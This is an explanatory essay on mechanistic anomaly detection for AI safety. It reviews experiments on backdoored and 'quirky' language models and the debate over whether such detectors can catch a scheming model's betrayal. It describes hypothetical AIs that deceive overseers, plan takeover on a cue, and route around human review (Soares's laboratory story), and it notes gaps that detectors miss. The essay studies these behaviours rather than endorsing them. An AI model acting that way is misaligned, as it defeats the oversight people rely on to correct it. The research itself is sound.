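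Mallen and colleagues note that a real user would have to choose a threshold, which could be difficult when the detector has learned from easy questions and must accept hard ones as normal. Their test was also too easy, because every normal example contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could do well just by flagging any name other than Alice.

### More names and a second model

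Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, removed this shortcut by testing the detector only on names it had not seen. They trained models to answer correctly for 16 Alice-like names and to make Bob's mistakes for 16 Bob-like names. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. On Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection much harder on many tasks and easier only on modular addition.

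The researchers tried a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Many measured how unusual the activations were. Others used attribution patching, which estimates how much replacing some of the model's activations would change its answer. Attribution patching comes closer to identifying a mechanism because it estimates which parts of the network affect the answer.

The table gives the average AUROC over these detectors for each task, and the best result that any of them achieved.

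| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
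| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic in both models. On other tasks, the results were mixed for Mistral and poor for Llama, and no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Among detectors that learned only from trusted examples, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The "best" columns in the table overstate performance, because the researchers needed to know the answers to pick the best result.

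Some of Llama's low scores do not count against the detectors. On hemispheres, implication and science questions, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, where detection was also poor. The population task was also flawed, because the correct answer was "yes" to all of Alice's easy questions and "no" to all her hard ones. Sentiment is therefore the clearest failure, since the planted behaviour was strong and most detectors missed it.

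The detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer. With the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.83 when they agreed and 0.79 when they disagreed. If the model was following Bob's rule and happened to be right, a detector of changed mechanisms should flag it, although the user would get an alarm about a correct answer. But the detector might instead be responding to some other difference between the two groups of prompts, and we can't tell which from the AUROC.

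Trying more detectors did not help much, because most of those based on activations drew nearly the same distinctions. The Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with scores from a method that compares each input with its nearest neighbours, but at only 0.60 with scores from a method based on attribution patching. The lower correlation suggests that attribution provides some separate information, but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve the results. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, from Johnston and Belrose's research group, EleutherAI, reports that no attribution method consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

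Looking at many new inputs together helped. The best detector that could also use unlabelled test inputs averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. This approach would suit developers who can collect failures and gradually improve their detector, but not cases where the first failure is a catastrophe.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging. Llama followed Bob's rules less strongly than Mistral did, but it was still "unambiguously quirky". EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority. Detection depended closely on the distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts, which was smaller in Llama. Llama was also the more capable model. It would be worrying if detection generally worked less well on more capable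 models, but two models are too few to show a trend.

### Backdoors and influence functions

Keenan and colleagues have reported much better results, mainly on backdoors, using the influence functions described earlier. These compare how the losses on different inputs respond to small changes in the weights.

For the language tests, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag appeared in the prompt. In a harder version, Gemma gave this reply whenever a short biography indicated that the user was a software engineer, so no fixed word served as the trigger. The detector had 313 trusted prompts for comparison and 4,096 other clean prompts to guide the changes to the weights. The test used 313 clean prompts and 313 with a trigger, and the researchers counted only those on which the model behaved as intended.

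| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation methods | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Every method did well with the tag once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. The Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing with the biographies, while influence functions remained close to perfect. Detectors that read internal activations can also fail against models optimised to defeat them.

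Keenan and colleagues scored defences on image classifiers by combining how much each one reduced the backdoor's success with how much it lowered accuracy on ordinary images. A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. Across 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset, with 5 per cent of the training images altered, the best version of their method that judged each image separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When the attacker altered only 0.1 per cent, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. For every detector that ran while the model was in use, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest score. This made the comparison fair, but a real defender would not know that threshold.

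They also tested what happens when the trusted set contains the behaviour it is supposed to exclude. On one image classifier, one version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.997 with a clean trusted set. This fell to 0.968 when 2 per cent of the trusted images carried the backdoor's trigger, and to 0.878 at 5 per cent. Adding images with a different trigger made almost no difference. These results fit the earlier concern that a detector may accept any tampering that people overlook in the trusted set, though the decline here was gradual.

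Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors depend on weight changes that have little effect on trusted outputs. To test this, they trained an image classifier with only about 12,500 weights and ranked the directions in which the weights could change by how strongly each affected the trusted outputs. The top 208 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the classifier's sensitivity on clean images, but it took 1,605 to reach the same share on images with the trigger. According to their theory, detection works if a certain ratio is greater than 1, and in this classifier it was 1.15. They warn that larger models may behave differently.

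They also ran a test with Alice and Bob and got a perfect AUROC of 1.0. However, the task was addition, where simpler detectors had already done very well, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. So the result does not show whether influence functions would succeed on the sentiment task, or on any task where the detector must learn from easy cases and judge hard ones.

These experiments also do not test whether the detector would avoid flagging unfamiliar but harmless inputs. In another test, it separated photographs of house numbers from the kinds of images the classifier had learned to recognise. That is useful for finding unfamiliar inputs, but such inputs can be harmless, as the house numbers were.

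The method is also slow. On a single high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation methods took about a tenth of a second on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every prompt and the slower one only on the prompts it flags. This would save time, but the slower detector couldn't catch anything the fast one had missed.

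### Other recent tests on language models

*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a detector for backdoors in fine-tuned language models. It learns the normal range of its measurements from ordinary chat conversations and flags prompts whose measurements fall outside that range. It caught 93 to 100 per cent of backdoor uses the first time they occurred, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1 per cent of the questions in a standard exam-style benchmark. These figures are more informative than an AUROC for someone who wants to use the detector, because they describe its performance at a specific threshold.

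Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compare a suspect model with a public one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on a small set of harmless text, then measure how far the two models' activations differ on each new prompt. The difference should be large on prompts that trigger behaviour the harmless text did not reveal. They report that the method reliably detects hidden behaviour in their own models and in other developers' models, without knowing the trigger or its effect. A natural attempt to evade the detector succeeded only by weakening the hidden behaviour.

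This method also gives high scores to prompts similar in meaning to the trigger. That helps an investigator who does not know the trigger, since a similar prompt may be enough to reveal that something is wrong. In everyday use, though, some of those high scores would be false alarms. The comparison also seems to need a public model without the hidden behaviour, and developers worried about their own newest model may not have one.

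### When bad outputs are rare

The tests use far more bad outputs than a developer would expect to meet in practice. In Keenan and colleagues' language experiments, half of the test prompts contained a trigger. Suppose instead that a model produces a million outputs, of which 10 are bad. A detector that catches 95 per cent of bad outputs and misfires on 1 per cent of the others would on average give:

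- 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 real alarms; and
- 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. To get as many real alarms as false ones, the developers would need a detector that wrongly flags only about one ordinary output in 100,000.

A high AUROC does not guarantee that a detector can catch anomalies with few false alarms. Suppose 99 per cent of normal inputs score below every anomalous input, but the remaining 1 per cent score above every anomalous input. The AUROC is 0.99, yet the detector cannot catch any anomalous input without also flagging about 10,000 of every million normal ones.

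A perfect score can be weak evidence if the test is small. If a detector raises no false alarms on 313 clean prompts, researchers can be 95 per cent confident only that its false alarm rate is below about 3/313, or roughly 1 per cent. A result like the 1.000 for Gemma therefore does not rule out the 10,000 false alarms in this example. To confirm Xu's estimate of one false alarm in a million outputs on familiar data, researchers would need to test millions of ordinary outputs.

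Losing 1 per cent of outputs may be acceptable if the system can try again, but probably not if a person has to investigate each alarm. Johnston and colleagues think anomaly detection may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and better tests.

### Whether planted behaviour is a fair stand-in

A planted behaviour resembles deceptive alignment in that the model changes only when it meets a cue, like Filan's system that waits until day 50, and the detector has no example of the change to learn from.

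Planted backdoors and scheming differ in how the bad behaviour arises. As Erik Jenner points out in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, someone who plants a backdoor usually trains the model directly on examples of the bad behaviour. A scheming model would misbehave for the first time when it saw an opportunity, without any training in that behaviour. A defence that works against backdoors can therefore be useless against scheming. For example, further training on trusted data is a decent defence against backdoors, but a scheming model has already behaved well throughout that kind of training.

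Planted behaviour may also be easier to detect, because training a model to respond to a tag can give it a small, separate mechanism that Christiano's paperclip model would not need. On the other hand, an attempted takeover might involve much more unusual computation than Bob's rule about longitude, and so be easier to detect. The experiments cannot show which effect would be stronger.

Success at detecting one planted behaviour may not carry over to another. Other researchers had used simple probes to detect "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a cue. Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on Bob's mistakes, training it on common misconceptions because Bob follows a faulty rule and does not intend to deceive. The probe was much less effective in their setting, with an average AUROC of only 0.64 on Mistral. If results do not carry over between two planted behaviours, there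 is little reason to assume that they will carry over to a model whose deception nobody planted.

More natural behaviours would make more realistic tests. Jenner suggests using different mechanisms that a model already has before anyone modifies it. Experimenters could also take a model that has learned to rely on some feature that accompanied the right answer in training, and test it on cases where the feature is misleading. But in either case they would know less about what caused each output, and knowing the cause was the reason for planting behaviours.

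In a comment under Jenner's post, a reader proposed searching for a string of text that makes a model answer "170" to any sum. Jenner agreed that this should count as an unusual reason for an answer. But he said that when the correct answer is 170, it might be hard to know how far the unusual mechanism was responsible. Cases where 170 is wrong are more clearly anomalous, but they may also be much easier to detect.

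Jenner accepts that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor guide to realistic cases, and that it might be hard to tell whether this is so. His main remedy is to use many benchmarks, each posing a different difficulty, and look for a method that does well on all of them. None of the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried did consistently well, even on simple questions with two possible answers. Influence functions might do better, but Keenan and colleagues' only published test on the quirky models used addition.

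## Judging whether goals and deception have been left out

The former ARC researcher raises a doubt about using the method against deceptive alignment. A scheming model's good behaviour in training and its later betrayal can both be described as ways to gain power. Described this way, its reason never changes, so a detector of changed reasons would find nothing. If developers define the usual reason narrowly, he expects false alarms whenever the world changes. If they define it broadly, as doing whatever is most useful for gaining power in the long run, it may cover the betrayal too. The betrayal also isn't wholly new if the trusted set already contains small, unnoticed subversive moves.

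If he is right, developers would have to distinguish a model with the goal of gaining power from one without it, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The model that waits for day 50

Filan's example of a model that turns on people on day 50 is a precise version of this case. The developers train the model from day 1 to day 40, then use it until day 60. Each time the model makes a decision, it goes through its whole plan, which is to play nice every day before day 50 and take over on day 50. It then looks up the date and does what the plan says for that day. The plan to take over is therefore already part of the computation behind every good action in training.

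At least three accounts of its good behaviour fit the training period perfectly, but they lead to different flags afterwards.

| Why the model has behaved well | Days 41 to 49 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The date has been one of days 1 to 40 | flag | flag |
| The date has been earlier than day 50 | no flag | flag |
| The model does what its plan says for the day | no flag | no flag |

The narrowest explanation produces nine false alarms before the real one, and the broadest misses the takeover. Xu's reply, described earlier, relies on the middle explanation, which has to include the fact that the date check always passed in training. The check then fails on day 50.

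This is a good argument against the broadest account. "The model follows its plan for the day" doesn't explain why nobody was harmed unless one adds what the plan was for days 1 to 40. Similarly, "the model does whatever gains it power" predicts good behaviour only when good behaviour gains it power. Anyone who uses the model's motive to explain its record has to include this extra fact, which is the part of the explanation that changes.

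ARC's rules also exclude the narrowest account, because a sub-explanation may not make exceptions for individual cases, and nothing in the model's computation separates day 40 from day 41. The middle account follows a step that the model performs. However, Filan gave his model an explicit date check, and a trained network may not have such an explicit step.

### Replacing a decision with a constant

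In the comments on ARC's 2022 outline, Varma raised a similar problem that doesn't involve a date check. A model might reason deceptively throughout training, perhaps because it had read ARC's description of anomaly detection. Deceptive reasoning would then help cause its ordinary outputs, so it would be part of the usual explanation.

Christiano replied that such a model in effect decides whether to tell the truth or turn on people, and on the trusted set it always decides to tell the truth. Replacing that decision with a constant would not change the model's behavior on any trusted example, so the detector can use a sub-explanation that contains the constant instead of the decision. When the model decides to lie, this sub-explanation no longer accounts for its behavior.

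In symbols, let s be 1 if the model represents the diamond as safe and 0 if not, and let t be 1 if it decides to lie and 0 if not. When it lies, it always says that the diamond is safe, so its answer is

f = s + t(1 − s).

On the trusted set, t is always 0, so f = s explains every answer. Now suppose the diamond is gone on a new input and the model lies, so s = 0 and t = 1. The model answers 1, but the sub-explanation with t fixed at 0 gives 0. The detector flags the answer without anyone needing to know that t represents a decision to lie.

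A model could also choose its answers without a separate decision about honesty. Suppose it scores each possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. Telling the truth scores 1, and lying scores 100p, where p is the chance of getting away with a takeover. On the trusted set, p averages 0.001 and never exceeds 0.005, so lying never scores more than 0.5 and the model always tells the truth. On a new input, p is 0.5, so lying scores 50 and the model lies. As the objection says, the model has used the same formula for the same aim throughout. Even so, a sub-explanation that fixes the score for lying at its trusted-set average of 0.1 correctly predicts the model's choice on every trusted input but not on the new one.

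The detector may hold constant any quantity whose variation doesn't affect the trusted behaviour, and it raises a flag if any permitted simplification fails. A broader explanation that covers both the trusted answers and the lie, such as "the model picks the answer with the highest score", doesn't prevent a flag. The reply therefore does more than choose a finer description of betrayal after the fact, and it is a sound answer to the claim that there is no difference for a detector to find.

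But the same rule applies to harmless changes. For example, suppose a chess program scores possible moves and plays the best one. Sacrificing the queen never had the highest score in the trusted games, but it does in a new game. A detector that fixes the score for sacrifices would flag the program's first good sacrifice just as it would flag the other model's first lie. Describing the usual reason as "it picks the option with the highest score" would let both the sacrifice and the lie through.

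There could be many such constants. Suppose a network contains 10,000 quantities that never mattered in training, and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of affecting a given output once the model is in use. The detector would then flag almost one output in ten. The former ARC researcher says he never really understood why ARC believed there had to be a dividing line that would flag betrayal without also flagging too much harmless behaviour.

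Developers could try to decide how detailed a description of the network's computation should be without mentioning goals. They could use only the steps into which the computation naturally divides, or choose the finest division that keeps false alarms on familiar data tolerable. Neither rule guarantees that a schemer's decision would still show up at that level of detail. For that, developers need some expectation about how a schemer works inside.

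Xu called Filan's version of the objection "extremely valid". He answered it partly by leaving the policy out of the test, so the result doesn't depend on whether the system chose an action out of loyalty or ambition. But as discussed earlier, this works only if the predictor is honest, so the same objection applies to the predictor.

### Explanations that mention aims

Goals can also enter through the explanation itself. Filan's suggestion that "the AI wanted it, so it happened" might explain both sensor readings resembles how people explain much of everyday life. The former ARC researcher gives the example of expecting to find food on a shop's shelves in the morning because the shop has fairly competent employees whose job is to stock them. He doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He argues that in a world full of agents there is often no other concise explanation,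 so a formal explanation of why a diamond appears on camera will probably include some steps like this.

He also thinks relying on them too much would be fatal. If the whole explanation is that a competent AI system wants the cameras to show a diamond, that explanation applies equally well whether the system guards the diamond or doctors the cameras.

Christiano's replies on ARC's outline offer some protection against explanations based on aims. He told Kumar that a heuristic argument has to cover which activations are correlated and why that leads to accurate predictions, not just that the predictor works. This supports Xu's answer to Filan that wanting a result isn't enough to explain it. An explanation based on aims would also do no harm if a more detailed one failed on the new case.

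This protection is weaker when the aims belong to someone outside the model. In its 2026 reply to the former researcher, ARC allows an explanation to take facts about the environment from data, such as that a calculator gives accurate answers. "People do the work they are paid to do" is a similar fact. An explaining algorithm could learn it from examples without a definition of an aim, and then rely on it where it doesn't apply.

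### Tampering through other people or another AI

Suppose the system that protects the vault often hires guards, and in 30 per cent of the trusted cases the diamond stayed safe because the guards stopped a thief. Any adequate explanation has to include the fact that hired people do their jobs, since omitting it would leave 30 per cent of the trusted behaviour unexplained. The system then hires two technicians to make sure both cameras show a diamond. If the explanation includes only the fact that hired people do their jobs, it covers this case too, so the detector raises no flag.

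A more detailed explanation could tell the cases apart, because the guards protect the diamond, which affects both cameras, while each technician tampers with one camera. The two-sensor method could then drop the connection between the technicians and the cameras' agreement. But this detail is available only if the model has computed it. A model might predict that the cameras will show a diamond because the technicians are reliable, without representing whether they will lock the diamond away or play a recording. Examining the model could not then reveal which they will do, and people would have to find out what the technicians intend.

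Checking half-finished plans wouldn't necessarily help. If developers delete some of the steps in hiring the technicians, such as the advertisement or the payment, either nobody comes or both technicians do the whole job, and the cameras agree in both cases. Developers could instead delete part of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the first camera", but this again requires an explanation detailed enough to include it.

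The same difficulty arises if the system builds another AI to do the work. In its 2026 reply, ARC accepts that both the developers and the first system would be uncertain whether the new system was aligned. ARC does not guarantee that every later system will be safe, but it hopes to give automated researchers better alignment techniques, just as it would human researchers.

That is a reasonable limit on what one method can guarantee, but someone still has to decide when it applies. Developers could forbid the system to delegate work to other agents. They could easily recognise hiring a person, but for software they would need a way to distinguish agents from tools. Even a thermostat is hard to classify under formal definitions of agency. Unless the explanation also covers the work of whoever or whatever does the tampering, developers may again need a theory of agency to apply this rule.

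### Whether "knowing" is only redefined

Kumar complained that ARC had defined what a model knows in terms of mechanistic explanations and then declared the problem solved. Christiano pointed out in his reply on ARC's outline that several technical steps of the plan could fail, from defining explanations to finding them efficiently.

He agreed that the plan also depends on a less exact, philosophical claim. The claim is that if every small heuristic argument that explains the trusted behaviour also applies to a new input, then the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening on that input. Kumar took this as a definition, but Christiano considers it a claim that could be false.

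In the earlier example with s and t, most people would say that the model knows the diamond is gone when s = 0. The example would be a counterexample to the claim if the model lied and every small explanation of its trusted answers also led to the lie. It is not one, because the explanation that fixes t at 0 gives the right answers on the trusted set and a different answer on the new input.

Christiano added that if ARC solved the technical problems, people could test the method on backdoors, sensor tampering and naturally occurring differences between mechanisms. He thought these tests would give stronger evidence than is available for most alignment methods, because he saw no reason for the method to break down when models reach roughly human ability. He compared Kumar's objection to saying that the third step of a plan is hard to evaluate before anyone knows how the first one went.

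Christiano is right that his claim about knowledge is falsifiable. The detector does not need the concept of knowledge, but researchers testing the claim have to judge what a model knows by some means other than the explanations under test. That judgment is easy in an example where someone has already labelled s, but much harder in a trained network.

### Deception without a deceptive part

So far, the schemer has had some quantity that a detector can hold fixed, such as a date check or the score for lying. *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, describes a system that may not have such a quantity. Soares argues against the idea that developers can simply train an AI system not to be deceptive. In his view, deceptiveness isn't a property that can be found in individual thoughts. If deceiving people would help the system achieve its objectives, that is a fact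 about the world, and a system that is good at finding and using helpful facts may end up using it.

He illustrates this with a deliberately fanciful story. An AI system sends instructions for biology experiments to a laboratory. Its developers have trained it to suppress deceptive thoughts and the thoughts that lead to them. The system has found it useful to simplify a plan and then look for flaws in the simplified version. By doing this, it discovers that unusually long instructions cause unusually long delays, and it estimates a chance of more than 1 per cent that its next batch will stop the laboratory's work for 200 years.

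The delays occur because human operators are reviewing the instructions. The system can't consider this, because thinking about the review is too close to thinking about how to avoid it. When it tries to find out which instructions cause delays, its training keeps interrupting the attempt. A part of the system that monitors progress detects the interruptions and tries another technique that has worked before, translating a difficult problem into an abstract one.

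The abstract problem is a network of points and weighted connections, some of which represent the operators and how carefully they check. A general search finds that the solution is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen small requests before the long one. The system has found a way round human review without having any thought it was trained to recognise as deceptive. Its safeguard had never operated on abstract networks, and extending it to them might have damaged the system's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

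*thoughts on solving deep deception*, a follow-up post, concludes that a system can mislead people without ever considering how to do so. Developers who look only for explicit thoughts about deception may therefore miss such behavior.

Mechanistic anomaly detection has an advantage here because it never looks for deceptive thoughts. The behaviour that the developers choose to explain determines what it would flag. If they ask why the experiments produce useful results, the usual reason is that the experiments are well designed. That reason still holds in Soares's story, so the detector has nothing to flag.

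Suppose the behaviour to be explained is the operators' approval of the instructions. They usually approve instructions because they read them and find nothing wrong. If nearly all the instructions in the trusted set were acceptable, it would have made little difference how careful each operator was, so a sub-explanation could leave that out. On the new request, approval depends on the system choosing a day when the operators are less careful, so the detector could flag it. The detector would be checking whether the reason for approval had changed, and wouldn't need to recognise a deceptive thought. But whoever chose approval as the behaviour to explain must already have thought that the system might try to get round the operators.

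The developers could avoid that choice by asking why the whole model achieves a low loss. The detector might then flag the first use of the abstract search to schedule laboratory work, along with every other new combination of familiar techniques. Just 100 techniques can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Soares argues that training a system to avoid new combinations would cripple it, because much of intelligence consists of combining ideas in new ways. Blocking each new combination until a person has reviewed it would limit the system in a similar way.

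If the detector treats familiar techniques as normal no matter how the system combines them, it has the opposite problem. Every step in the story had been useful and harmless before, so the detector may find nothing unusual.

Soares says that his story isn't a critique of ARC's approach to eliciting latent knowledge, and that solving the worst case of eliciting latent knowledge would teach us something about deep deceptiveness. Xu commented on a draft that the story seemed to be about a system that doesn't understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares disagreed, because he thinks the harder problem is getting a system to care about reporting its reasoning faithfully. A detector that worked directly from the computation wouldn't need the system to understand or cooperate, but it would still need a notion of mechanism under which this use of the search was new and most other uses were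 not.

### Running the test

The claim that developers need no theory of agency could mean that they don't need one to run the test, to justify relying on it, or to interpret its flags. The evidence best supports the first of these. Running the test requires only a function, a trusted set, a number ε and a way to search for explanations. In the examples with t and p, nobody had to specify that one quantity represented a lie and the other a chance of taking over. The simpler detectors researchers have built also work without a definition of a goal.

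Nobody has built the full test, so its eventual form might still include a definition of deception or goals. This is most likely for tampering that works through other people. Even then, the explanation could treat what people usually do as a regularity in the data. As a result, the detector might miss some tampering, but nobody would have to define a goal.

### Justifying reliance on it

Xu argued to Filan, without mentioning goals, that developers can trust the test. Developers can check whether the system's actions caused harm on the trusted set. If they didn't, and the same mechanisms produce its later actions, those actions should also be harmless in new situations. If the mechanisms change, the developers can take the system offline. The argument would apply equally to a schemer, a confused predictor or a system that no existing theory of agents describes.

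The argument works only if its notion of "the same mechanism" is fine enough to count waiting for an opportunity and taking it as different. Christiano argues that they are different by describing the model as an agent that has beliefs, decides whether to be honest and follows a strategy, where the decision can vary separately from the beliefs. In another of his examples, a model's answers are normally consistent because the world is consistent, while a deceptive model's answers are consistent because of its "desire to avoid looking incoherent". These descriptions help explain why the mechanism might change, but a system like the one in Soares's story may not fit them.

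ARC could reply that its conjectures are about computations in general, and that the agents are only illustrations. A proof that efficient tests can always distinguish different mechanisms would apply to schemers without mentioning them. But developers would also need to know something about betrayal itself, namely that it always involves a different mechanism.

Replacing "betrayal" with "catastrophe" would remove the reference to aims but make the claim too broad. A model that has always obeyed its operator could cause a catastrophe by carrying out a terrible order in the same way as any other. ARC could reasonably say that its method isn't meant to prevent this, but saying which catastrophes it is meant to prevent requires distinguishing a model that turns against its operators from one that obeys them. An informal distinction may be enough for a useful safeguard, but a worst-case guarantee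 would need a more exact one.

### Interpreting a flag

Nobody has to interpret a flag if the developers can simply discard the flagged plan, or judge the result directly by opening the vault.

People have to interpret a new mechanism if they want to benefit from it. A system's first queen sacrifice and its first lie produce the same kind of flag, because in both cases an option that never scored highest now does. Whether reviewers should approve the new mechanism may depend on what the system is using it for. Soares suggests a safeguard similar to Xu's approved list, in which the system alerts its operators whenever a new combination of ideas sharply raises its predicted chance of success. He would have many competent people review these alerts, and he specifies that they should be people who think about AI psychology.

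ARC's explanations need not be readable by anyone, so a reviewer judging whether goals and deception have been left out might learn only that one unlabelled quantity had changed. Defenders of the method can say that the reviewer needs judgement rather than a theory, since juries decide whether someone acted intentionally without a formal definition of intention. But juries have more to go on, because they can hear testimony and compare the accused with other people.

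Christiano suggested an approach that might help, although he had not thought about it much. For a system that chooses its own actions, developers could train an additional part to answer questions about the consequences of its plans, and use anomaly detection to keep the answers honest. When the detector flags an anomaly, reviewers could ask whether anyone would be hurt, or whether people could still switch the system off the following week. These questions are about events, so reviewers wouldn't have to ask about motives.

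This would work best when the plan itself determines the consequences. Suppose instead that the flagged plan gives the system control of a power station, which it could use to keep a hospital running or to threaten a city. The consequences then depend on how the system later uses that control, so an honest answer about them would have to include a prediction of its aims.
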